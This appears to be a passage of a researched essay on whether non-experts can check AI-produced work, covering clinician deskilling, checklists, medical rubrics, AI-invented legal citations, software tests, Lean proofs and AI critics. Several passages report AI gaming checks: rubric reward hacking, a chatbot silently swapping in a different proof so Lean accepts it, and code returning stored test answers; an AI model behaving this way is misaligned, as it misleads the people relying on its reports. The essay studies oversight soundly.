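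The patients also changed. Poland suspended its colorectal cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower. They couldn't fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was missing for 37% of patients, or for how long the doctors spent looking, which wasn't recorded. If busier doctors hurried, that alone could have lowered the rate.

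Lost skill may not explain the whole drop. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. In randomised trials, the same kind of AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so if the only change had been that doctors got worse without AI, one might expect the rate with AI to exceed the old one. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made the doctors in them worse at examinations without it.

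The doctors had also kept practising, since almost half of the examinations in the second period were done without AI. It seems unlikely that doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months while still looking for them unaided on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. Marcin Romańczyk was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to overreliance, according to *Fortune* (Rogelberg, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment with mammograms in which people detected less when they expected AI support. If this explanation is right, the doctors lost effort or attention, which could recover much faster than a forgotten skill.

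Gan and Gan (September 2026) say that the colonoscopy study does not by itself separate lost skill from changes in effort, patients or other conditions. An editorial called *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a different colonoscopy study as "a reassuring signal". That study tracked doctors' learning curves at a single centre for three years. Both findings could be right, because doctors who are still learning may improve overall even if AI makes them rely less on themselves. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI.

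The Polish study also measured production skill, not checking skill, because the doctors had to find the adenomas unaided. To measure checking, researchers would have to test whether the doctors had become worse at finding growths the AI missed or at rejecting its false alarms. Finding missed growths requires searching the bowel, so the two skills overlap a great deal here. They probably overlap less in work such as translation, where the checker has a complete draft to compare with the original.

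### Does checking keep the skill alive?

People who check all day may practise enough of the work to stay good at it. Casner and colleagues considered this possibility for pilots, who are supposed to follow and verify what the navigation computer does. About every two minutes as the pilots flew, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were on something other than the flight 20% of the time when they used the computer and 5% when they navigated without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in errors).

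One would expect this correlation if attentive supervision preserves skill. But the researchers measured attention only during the simulator session, and with 16 pilots the true correlation could be much weaker or stronger. Conscientious pilots may also pay more attention and navigate better without one causing the other. Casner and colleagues recommend studying whether active monitoring preserves skill, and question whether people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

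Practice at spotting faults may not help either. Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised recognising puzzling instrument readings during airline training, and they handled the three faults no better than the other nine. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, though, the study could easily have missed a benefit.

Bainbridge's account suggests that whether checkers keep their skills depends on how they check. If knowledge lasts only when people use it and find out whether they were right, a lawyer who lists the clauses a lease needs before opening the AI's draft gets some of that practice, while one who just reads and approves the draft gets very little. Bainbridge also wonders how much operators learn about a process if a display presents it so clearly that they don't have to think. An AI's summary of its own code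 changes could likewise make each review easier while teaching the reviewer less about the code.

None of these studies measured how fast checking skill fades in people who have stopped producing but still check. The forgetting studies tested people who had stopped using a skill completely. The pilots were mostly tested on tasks that the automation normally does for them, and the doctors worked unaided. Checking skill could fade more slowly than production skill, or improve, because checkers use it every day. But it could fade just as fast if people recognise faults mainly by imagining how they would have done the work.

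Gan and Gan propose linking records of the work people do to repeated tests of how well they detect errors. A study that tested post-editors before and after a long period of checking would be more informative if it randomly assigned some translators to keep translating and others only to check. Using short texts that need no background would keep lost awareness from affecting the results. If the people who only checked became worse at translating but their error detection (d′) held steady, their past practice would have been enough for checking, at least for the length of the study.

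## Can checklists and rubrics stand in for expertise?

Someone whose checking skill has faded, or was never strong, might still check well with a written list of what to look for. A checklist directs attention and prevents omissions. Pilots know how to fly, but they read one before every take-off because a tired pilot can forget a step such as setting the flaps.

A checklist helps less when the reader lacks the knowledge to answer its items. A passenger with a pilot's checklist wouldn't know which flap setting was right. A checklist also can't include a fault that nobody foresaw. Employers who hope that untrained staff can approve an AI's work with a good enough list have to overcome both problems.

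### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) followed up the experiment with the negative vacation days by testing whether a checklist helps, in *Less is More*. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that let users register for a web service. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' personal details to a log file when the database returned an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly.

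The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One got no special instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two got the same security instructions and a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, adapted from a widely used list of 78, and two of the 22 related to the flaws. The other had seven items, all relevant to this code.

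| What the reviewers received | People | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction to look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction raised the hit rate across the two flaws from 12% to 54%, which is about an eightfold increase in the odds (finds relative to misses). Neither checklist made a significant further difference, even though the researchers had tailored the short one to these flaws. With about 40 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 10 percentage points. Everyone's code contained both flaws, so we can't tell from the results whether the instruction made reviewers better at telling flawed code from sound code (d′) or just readier to flag things.

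The reviewers' comments help explain why the checklists added so little. Most of those who had a checklist and still missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge. One "wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable" and had judged it a good choice. A checklist item about weak algorithms doesn't help a reviewer who thinks MD5 is strong. Finding the log flaw depended more on attention, and one reviewer who had missed it went back and found it after reading the relevant item. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 called it helpful. A few ignored it or read it only after finishing the review.

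People with the right knowledge often didn't need the checklist. The only reviewer to find the log flaw without instructions worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this kind of mistake. Two security engineers who tried the task for the researchers found both flaws before reading the checklist.

A checklist item can also be correct in general but wrong for a particular case. Braz and colleagues give the example of a reminder to store passwords only in scrambled form. This protects users if someone steals the password file, but it rules out some ways of setting up a secure connection. The developer has to decide which matters more without help from the checklist.

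### Older experiments on inspecting code

Software companies were using checklists to inspect code long before AI could write it, and experiments on them have had mixed results. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections of the same piece of code and found no significant benefit. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers with a checklist found about 35% of the defects and those without one about 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Braz and colleagues describe an experiment in which undergraduates with a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms. The 2009 experiment also used students, so inexperience doesn't explain why the results differ.

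Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, identify several weaknesses of checklists. People usually write them from past defects, so inspectors may overlook classes of defect that nobody has caught yet. The lists tend to be too long and rarely explain how to answer a question. Inspectors don't have to record how they reached an answer, so nobody else can retrace their reasoning.

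Perspective-based reading, an alternative to checklists, gives each code inspector a role. One member of a pair reads the code as its tester and the other as an analyst, and both have to write something down as they read, such as test cases or a description of what a function does. In one experiment, sixty professional developers at Bosch Telecom used both methods on different pieces of code. Pairs found more defects with perspective-based reading than with a checklist, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on average, and spent less time per defect. No group read without any aid, so the experiment doesn't show whether the checklist was better than nothing.

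Writing test cases forces a reviewer to work out what the code should do, a step that someone ticking boxes can skip. It also requires the reviewer to write some code, so the method helps reviewers make better use of skill they already have but would be little use to someone who can't write a test.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

AI developers have to judge thousands of responses to questions with no single right answer. Many now use a rubric, a list of written criteria with points attached. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, from 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it combines 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. A language model then marks which criteria each response meets.

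Suppose a user describes chest pain spreading to the left arm. A physician might write a rubric that gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 4 for asking about an aspirin allergy, and takes off 8 for suggesting they wait until morning. An answer that does the first two and avoids the third scores 14 out of 14. It would still score 14 if it also recommended ten times the right dose of aspirin, because no criterion covers the dose. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example of the same problem, in which a factual error goes unchecked because the rubric lacks an essential criterion. In its other example, a criterion is so loosely worded that a wrong answer passes.

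Even physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, in which at least two physicians had applied the same criterion to the same answer. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They ticked "met" 77% of the time, and two people ticking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict.

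Physicians were more likely to disagree when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer questions might help, though missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation. The wording of the criteria and the physician's leniency did not explain much of it either.

The model that applied the HealthBench rubrics, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a modest result because physicians often disagreed. Newer models performed similarly in *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on online medical consultations in China, where three AI judges agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as the judges agreed with one another. GPT-5 agreed with the physicians more on criteria that penalise faults (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than on criteria that reward good features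 (0.77). *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the difficult cases were often plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care.

A model can apply a physician's criteria roughly as a physician would. A layperson may not be able to, because models are trained on a great deal of medical text that most laypeople haven't read. Agreement between models and physicians on the listed criteria also doesn't show that the list is complete.

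### Where the expertise goes

How much someone needs to know to apply a criterion depends on how it is written. "Does the code use a secure algorithm for passwords?" requires knowing which algorithms are secure, while "Does the code use MD5?" requires only a text search, because whoever wrote the question already knew that MD5 is weak. Likewise, anyone can check that an answer gives a dose of 300 milligrams, but only someone with medical knowledge can check that the dose is safe. Specific criteria let a non-expert use an expert's knowledge, but they cover only the problems the expert listed, so a search for MD5 would miss other weak algorithms.

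Writing specific criteria takes a lot of expert time. HealthBench had roughly one physician for every 19 conversations. Experts have since written similar rubrics for other fields, and *GenRubric* (2026) tests its method on 700 questions with expert-written criteria in healthcare, finance, law and research. That time is worth spending on a benchmark used to test many models, but for a single contract, working out what a good version must contain could take as long as reviewing the draft.

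Researchers are trying to get AI to write the criteria instead. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models given only the question captured some of the general intent of human-written rubrics but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions helped. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several rubrics, choose the one that best separates good answers from bad, add criteria for faults it missed and remove shallow ones. Scores from these rubrics matched scores from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's scores did.

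The researchers still judge an AI's rubric by how closely it matches an expert's. That is reasonable for research, but it means an expert has to write the standard for each new field. This comparison would also make it hard to tell whether an AI's rubric was better than the expert's, for example because it listed a fault the expert hadn't thought of.

Checklists and rubrics go out of date. The MD5 hash function was once a common choice, so an old security checklist could approve it even though it is no longer secure. A model trained to score well on a rubric may also learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Whoever fixes these gaps has to recognise bad answers that score well, which is the checking skill the rubric was meant to replace.

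### Checking an AI-drafted brief

A legal brief shows how much of a check a list can hand to a non-expert. Suppose an AI has drafted one that cites earlier cases. A reviewer could ask four questions about it:

| Question | What the reviewer needs | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | A legal database | Almost anyone, after brief instruction |
| Is the quotation exact? | The text of the judgment | Anyone who can search a document |
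| Does the case support the point? | The ability to tell what the court decided from what it merely discussed | A lawyer, or a law student or paralegal with enough training |
| Is a controlling authority missing? | Knowledge of the area of law, or a thorough search | A lawyer who knows that area |

A controlling authority is a statute or decision that the court has to follow.

Experience gives a lawyer little advantage in spotting an invented case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of AI errors in court documents, explained why in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Citations follow a standard format, so an AI can easily produce a convincing fake, and no lawyer knows every past case, so somebody has to look the citation up. His database had about 1,600 examples from 35 countries by June 2026, although it depends on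 people submitting them.

Court sanctions have mostly concerned checks that somebody could have done but didn't. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. At two minutes each, looking up all 60 would have taken two hours. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

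A court fined another New York lawyer $2,500. She claimed that she usually checks every citation by hand, but the judge replied that doing so would have exposed the fake citations instantly, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

Knowing about the risk didn't prevent these failures either. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois firm of about 440 lawyers, some of whom had published articles warning about unverified AI. Its policy required lawyers to review AI output "meticulously". A partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, and it invented a case. Other partners reviewed the brief, but the lead lawyer said he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000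 and the partner $10,000. A checklist item like "open every cited case, and write down who did it" would have suited this firm, because its lawyers had the skill to check the cases but didn't do it.

But confirming that the cases exist would not have been enough. The lead lawyer argued that only one of 58 citations was false, and the other side then identified 14 places where the cited cases did not support the point. Someone has to read and understand the judgments to find these errors. Suppose a brief says that a landlord must give 30 days' notice and quotes a real case word for word. If the quoted sentence comes from the losing side's argument, a clerk who searches for it will find it and tick the box, even though the sentence isn't part of the court's ruling.

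After a clerk found invented quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The Straits Times reports that the judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the original rulings or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000. The clerk had found only some of the draft's errors, but the lawyer treated them as the full list.

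Courts also have to decide who is responsible when several people sign a brief. In November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third had received the brief at the last minute, which left little time for any kind of check.

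Invented citations are the easiest errors to prove, so these cases probably make them look like a larger share of AI's legal errors than they are. The New York court that imposed the $2,500 fine counted only completely made-up citations. It left out real cases whose rulings the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized", though it called such citations grossly misleading. A missing authority is even harder to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

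To confirm that a brief omits no controlling authority, a reviewer has to rule out everything that might be missing. Omissions matter because American lawyers must tell the court about controlling authority that goes directly against their client if the other side hasn't. A checklist can include "search for adverse authority", but a novice could tick it after a poor search. A specialist could do better by listing the leading cases on a routine question, such as when a tenant may withhold rent, so that a paralegal can compare each brief with the list. The list would work until a higher court ruled on the question again, and then someone who follows that area of law would have to notice and update it.

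## Can tests and results let non-experts check the work?

Anyone can run a program to see whether it works, but a lawyer can't do that with a legal brief. Someone who has never written code can do an outcome check on an online shop by ordering a pair of shoes and seeing whether the right pair arrives.

Software tests can check cases a user would never get round to trying. A test gives the program an input and compares the output with the expected answer. For a postage calculator, one test might expect a price of £4 for a two-kilogram parcel. A manager who can't read code can run a thousand such tests with one command and count the failures. The last test is as strict as the first, and an AI's confident explanation can't change the result, so tests avoid errors caused by tiredness and automation bias.

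Tests only cover the inputs that somebody chose, but a proof assistant such as Lean can cover every case. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or from results it has already checked. If the author skips a step with a placeholder, Lean reports it.

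Someone who can't follow a single line of a Lean proof can still run Lean to check whether it is valid, much as they could check the certificate for a prime number.

### Should engineers still read an agent's code?

In 2026 programmers have been arguing about whether to read code that AI agents write. O'Reilly (2026), a technical publisher, describes two camps. One holds that code is now so easy to produce and throw away that engineers should concentrate on the system as a whole and its safeguards. The other warns that faults accumulate in unread code and that engineers learn nothing from approving code they haven't read.

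The case for accepting AI-written code without reading it is strongest when the person who takes the risk also sees the results. A commenter in the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better* accepts every change the AI makes to a one-person project and deals with problems as they appear. The commenter admits the code is worse but says the work goes faster.

Other people bear the consequences when a company does this. O'Reilly cites a Faros AI finding that companies that use a lot of AI have more than three times as many incidents in live systems per accepted change as companies that use little. CodeRabbit reports that changes co-written with AI contain 1.7 times as many bugs as changes written without it. Faros AI and CodeRabbit both sell tools to software teams, and CodeRabbit's tool reviews code. Companies that use a lot of AI may also differ in other ways, such as growing faster.

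O'Reilly suggests that engineers read every line of code that controls logins, permissions, payments or the deletion of data, but says they can review only the design of less critical code that has good tests. Reading code also gives engineers an understanding of the system that tests don't provide, and someone needs that understanding to repair the system when it fails. One engineer's rule is to submit an agent's code to the team only when able to pass a five-question quiz on it.

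This seems sensible, though O'Reilly offers no experiment to support it. It still requires expertise, because somebody has to know which code can move money and whether the tests are good.

### Wrong tests and missing tests

A test can itself be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies use to measure their models, with tests deciding whether a model's code changes solve each problem. People had screened the set for tests that would reject valid solutions, but when OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in February 2026, it found that at least 59.4% (82 problems) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share in the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, but those 82 alone are 16% of the 500. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued that problems with the tests, and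 the fact that models had seen some of the tasks in training, now limit what the benchmark shows about progress. OpenAI also judged about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to be broken.

A task might ask for an error message, and the test might accept only one exact wording that the task never mentioned. A manager who can't read code would see only that the work had failed the test, and would reject a sound solution.

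Tests can also let bad work through because they cover too little. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

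METR adjusted that estimate for how strict the maintainers were. It also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68%. It then divided the approval rate for AI patches by that figure, so 34% would count as 50%. Because the 68% comes from only 47 patches, it could easily be off by 13 points. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty, so "half" is approximate.

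Some of the rejected patches passed the tests even though they failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Those conventions matter to whoever has to change the code next year, though not to a user who only wants the program to work today. The AI agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old, so newer models may do better.

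METR's maintainers also looked at a few patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but a flawed test can wrongly reject a patch only if the patch is valid, and many of these were probably faulty.

### Results that come too late

Independent researcher Zietsman (2026) planted a fault in a function that calculates how much reserve fuel an aircraft needs. International rules require 45 minutes' worth for a piston aircraft and 30 for a jet, and the faulty code swapped the two. A piston aircraft would take off with 15 minutes too little reserve fuel, but most flights never use their reserve, so thousands would land safely without anyone noticing the fault. One test would expose it if the person writing the test knew the rule.

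If a program fails once in 10,000 uses, it takes about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Other results are certain to appear, but too late to help. A will that leaves the house to the wrong person may seem fine until the person who signed it dies.

When results come late, the first sign of an error may be the damage it causes. O'Reilly describes two outages at Amazon within three days in March 2026, each lasting about six hours, which cost millions in lost orders. Public reports linked the outages to AI-assisted code that nobody had properly checked before release. O'Reilly thinks a human reviewer might have caught the problem, but that is hard to know afterwards.

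### Passing the test without doing the job

Work can pass a test without serving its purpose. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true claim from school algebra, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1.

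They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. Without saying so, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A student using this method to check their own argument would wrongly conclude that it was right. The student wanted a check of one particular proof, but the test passes if Lean accepts any proof of the claim. An AI that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result can easily pass by replacing a broken argument.

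Software can fail in the same way. A program could pass all the postage calculator's tests by storing the expected answers and returning them, and then charge the wrong postage for any other parcel.

Sometimes the fault is in the specification. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved in more than 250 years, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writing it in Lean left out "greater than 2", a computer could disprove the statement at once, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. The disproof would be valid but would have no bearing on the actual conjecture.

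O'Reilly's advice on which code to read contains a similar slip. Its questions are whether a change controls access, money or data, whether a bug would cause more than 15 minutes of downtime, and whether the team can undo the change without manual work. A yes to any of these usually means an engineer should read every line. But a change that is easy to undo needs less scrutiny, so for the last question it should surely be a no that calls for a full read. Most readers would see what the article means, but a program that applied the rule literally would send easily reversible changes for full review and could skip that review for some that nobody can reverse.

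### What Lean settled about 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. They cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Few people could referee even one of these papers, so they are a good test of how far a mechanical check can replace an expert.

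About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Even a result with a Lean proof therefore left several questions open:

| Question about a result | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement follow from the axioms? | Lean |
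| Does the proof skip steps or add assumptions? | Lean, which can list them |
| Is the formal statement the theorem that mathematicians care about? | Someone who knows the field and can read Lean |
| Is the argument in the written paper correct? | A mathematician who reads the paper |
| Is the result new? | Someone who knows the literature |

Lean still saves a lot of expert work. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a machine can re-check those proofs, so someone checking only whether Lean proved the right theorems can read the formal statements instead of all 249 pages. That reader doesn't need to be able to find the proofs, but does need to understand every definition the statements use, because a wrong definition changes the theorem just as a missing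 condition does.

Checking a proof in Lean does not check the written paper that goes with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, and published a paper alongside Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences. One lemma (a smaller result used in the main proof) bounds one function in terms of another. The paper's version uses four extra derivatives of the second function, but the Lean version needs five, so Lean had verified a weaker lemma than the one in the paper. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differed in both the bound and the argument for it.

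They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper, because Lean hasn't checked that lemma.

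More than half of the results in the October release had no complete Lean proof, so checking them means reading them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ on whether its own audit or outside experts found the errors. A complete Lean proof can't depend on a sign error, though the accompanying paper can contain one, as the algebra example shows.

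Andrew Sutherland, an outside mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries mostly about the proofs not formalized in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that he also expects more errors to turn up.

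Some experts couldn't judge the papers because they couldn't follow them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

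The release has also been too large to check quickly. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of results, looking for new mathematical methods, but did not independently check several of the headline proofs. It also found manuscripts that depend on other, unverified manuscripts, so one hidden error could spread, as the sign error did.

Careful reading can turn up mistakes that don't overturn the theorem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. A layperson would have been right to believe the theorems, but a student who learned the proofs from those papers would have learned some false steps.

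All of these checks require access to the work. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. But it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Who can write the specification?

When an AI writes the program or the proof, people still have to decide what counts as correct, think of the cases most likely to go wrong, and write both in a form a computer can check. They also need to know which faults no test will catch. In a blog post on the limits of verification, Keles points out that even a perfect prover doesn't supply the right theorems to prove. He doubts that any two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system.

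Specifying is hard even for people who know the subject. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand, translating only the statements and working from the published papers. After they had reviewed their translations, AI audits found mistakes in 11 of them, which the researchers checked and fixed. Another seven theorems were false as stated because the papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 formal statements, has accepted 511 corrections of this kind.

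Those error rates show that specifying is a skill, but not that people learn it by producing the work themselves. Zietsman's experiments suggest that the experience needed can come from a field other than programming. In one, a program checked the order of diagnosis codes in a patient's record but didn't enforce the rule that a code for the cause of an injury, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis. Four AI reviewers each reviewed the program five times and always missed the fault. A test case written in plain English, in a format that software can run, caught it. Someone who assigns diagnosis codes at a hospital could write that test without being able to program, but even an excellent programmer couldn't write it without knowing the rule.

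An accident in an earlier experiment supports this. Zietsman had left comments in the code that stated the relevant rules, and realised that the AI reviewer was comparing the code with the comments, which served as a specification. But these were tiny programs with planted faults, and whoever wrote the test cases knew what the faults were, so the tests were bound to do well. A hospital coder writing tests for a new system wouldn't know which faults to test for.

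The coder may also have learned the rule by doing the coding that the program now does. So the person writing the specification may not need to be a programmer, but may need experience of the work that the software has taken over. Someone could learn a published rule by reading the guidelines, but unwritten rules are harder to learn. METR's maintainers rejected patches partly because of standards that the tests didn't cover, and a newcomer might take years to learn them.

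Writing down the criteria for acceptable work takes even experts a long time. FrontierCode, a 2026 benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's code. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building the tasks, including written criteria for acceptance, according to AI Beat (2026). As with expert-written rubrics, that total of at least 800 hours is easier to justify for a benchmark than for a single program. Cognition chose the maintainers for their programming experience, so their success doesn't show that people without it would fail.

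Experience building software probably helps most with cases that a user wouldn't imagine. A personnel manager could describe a company's vacation policy perfectly and never ask what happens if someone tries to buy a negative number of days. Professional testers routinely try negative numbers and empty lists, and a manager could learn that habit from a list of past failures. The manager would find it much harder to learn from such a list that a program might use memory after releasing it, because that requires knowing how programs handle memory.

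Writing a good specification therefore requires knowing the work that the program does, and often something about how programs fail, but it doesn't seem to require being able to write the program. None of these studies compared specifications by people who can produce the work with specifications by people who can't. Researchers could ask hospital coders who can't program, programmers who know nothing about medical coding, and pairs with one of each to write tests for the same software. They could then run each set of tests on a mix of sound and faulty programs and compare the d′. If the pairs did best, a company would need both kinds of knowledge, but not in the same person.

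## Can AI assistance make up for a checker's missing skill?

If one person can supply the knowledge of the hospital's coding rules and another the knowledge of how programs fail, perhaps an AI can replace one of them. Software teams already use AI critics, models that read a piece of work and list its possible faults. With a good critic, a checker might need much less skill.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argues, much as Christiano did, that critics find the flaws and people confirm them. If a critic points to a line of code and gives an input that makes it fail, a person only has to check that the code fails on that input.

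Leike also warned that the critic may miss bugs, and that it is hard to know when to trust it on tasks that people can't evaluate themselves. Even confirming a bug it reports can be difficult, because demonstrating the bug may take a complicated test that could itself contain a mistake.

### Critics and assistants

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked people to look for flaws in summaries, with and without critiques from a language model. According to Leike, the critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries written by AI, summaries written by people, and summaries with a subtle flaw planted in them. He called the effect fairly small at that stage.

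In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. It also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they mainly helped by checking which reported bugs were real. But they were paid code reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show that a non-programmer could have done the same.

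Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that non-experts who questioned a chat model about difficult multiple-choice questions did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation than successful checking. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy helps less as models come to know more of what people know.

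Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People got 55% right unaided and 71% after questioning GPT-3.5, which was still less than the 75% GPT-3.5 got right on its own.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better when the model was wrong. Some people caught the model's mistakes by getting it to contradict itself, which wouldn't work with a model that is consistent in its mistakes.

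In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. Experts thought that, for every wrong answer, at least one of these points was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Yet people with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Telling non-experts what to look up was apparently not enough, because they still had to recognise the significance of what they found.

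These models are several generations old. A newer critic would probably give better guidance, but a newer model would also make fewer obvious mistakes.

### Two models arguing

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge would only have to follow the argument.

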